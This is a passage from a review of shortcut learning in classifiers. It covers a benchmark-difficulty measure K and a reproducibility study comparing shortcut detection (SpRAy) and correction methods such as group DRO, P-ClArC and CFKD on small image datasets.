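A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the difficulty. K depends on how strong the correlation is, how easily the model learns the shortcut and how easily it learns the real task. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. It was −0.15 for MNLI with negation as the shortcut, so reweighting made the correct labels of the worst group slightly less probable. This fits the earlier finding that balancing is not enough for necessary features, though a single figure is weak evidence.

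They advise calculating K for one's own data, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this approach with two simpler rules on eight data sets. The first rule was to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The second was to use the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling the data to balance the groups.

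Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight data sets. The gains were small, however, and on a set of cat and dog photographs it scored 72.3%, far below the 80.0% for resampling. Average worst-group accuracy over all eight was 71.8% with the closest benchmark, 72.3% with resampling and 71.5% with group DRO. So the evidence supports discarding poor benchmarks more than it supports matching by K.

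K also doesn't identify the kind of feature. Measured by K, the closest benchmark to a set of real chest X-rays was one of birds pasted onto city backgrounds, because the two shortcuts were about equally troublesome. Calculating K requires a record of the shortcut for each example, so K can't help someone who hasn't found the shortcut.

### Finding and correcting a shortcut with few counterexamples

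Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested shortcut detection and correction together under harsh conditions. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions, for nine tasks in total. Each version of those four had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time in one or both classes, so the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger and had a natural shortcut, because mature follicles tend to be bigger.

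To detect shortcuts, they used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for each image of the parts that influenced the classifier, then groups similar maps, so that images classified by a watermark, for example, should end up together. They corrected the same biased networks with five methods, first with the true group of each image and then with the groups that SpRAy had found. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut, and then over the tasks:

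| Method | What it does | All nine tasks, true groups | Five tasks, true groups | Same five, detected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | retrains the last layer on equal groups | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | minimizes the loss on the worst group | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | removes the shortcut's direction from the representation | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
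| RR-ClArC | penalizes sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | adds edited images that a teacher has checked | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% (needs no groups) |

The last two columns cover only five tasks because SpRAy gave no usable groups for the other four. It worked well only when the shortcut was as simple as a bright background. In one task with a watermark, only 20% of the images it put in one of the rare groups belonged there. It also found the wrong shortcuts, such as a black bar on a few tissue slides instead of the colour that distinguished the two hospitals. Automatic grouping nearly always failed, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have drawn them.

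The small validation sets also made group accuracy a poor basis for choosing settings, because accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This may explain why some methods did better with the detected groups than with the true ones. The design also hurt DFR, which had to reuse training images that the networks had usually memorised.

Sampling can change a feature's kind, as happened with the tissue slides. Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital as independent of the label in the full collection. Delzer and Bender chose slides from two of the hospitals so that hospital and cancer were correlated, which made hospital a selected attribute.

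CFKD comes closest to identifying a feature's kind as it runs. It edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If a bolder watermark makes the classifier predict a smile but the mouth is the same, the teacher keeps the old label and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data. If the edit produced a real smile, CFKD discards the image. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a model trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods didn't have. Even so, CFKD brought no improvement on one of the two versions of the tissue slides.
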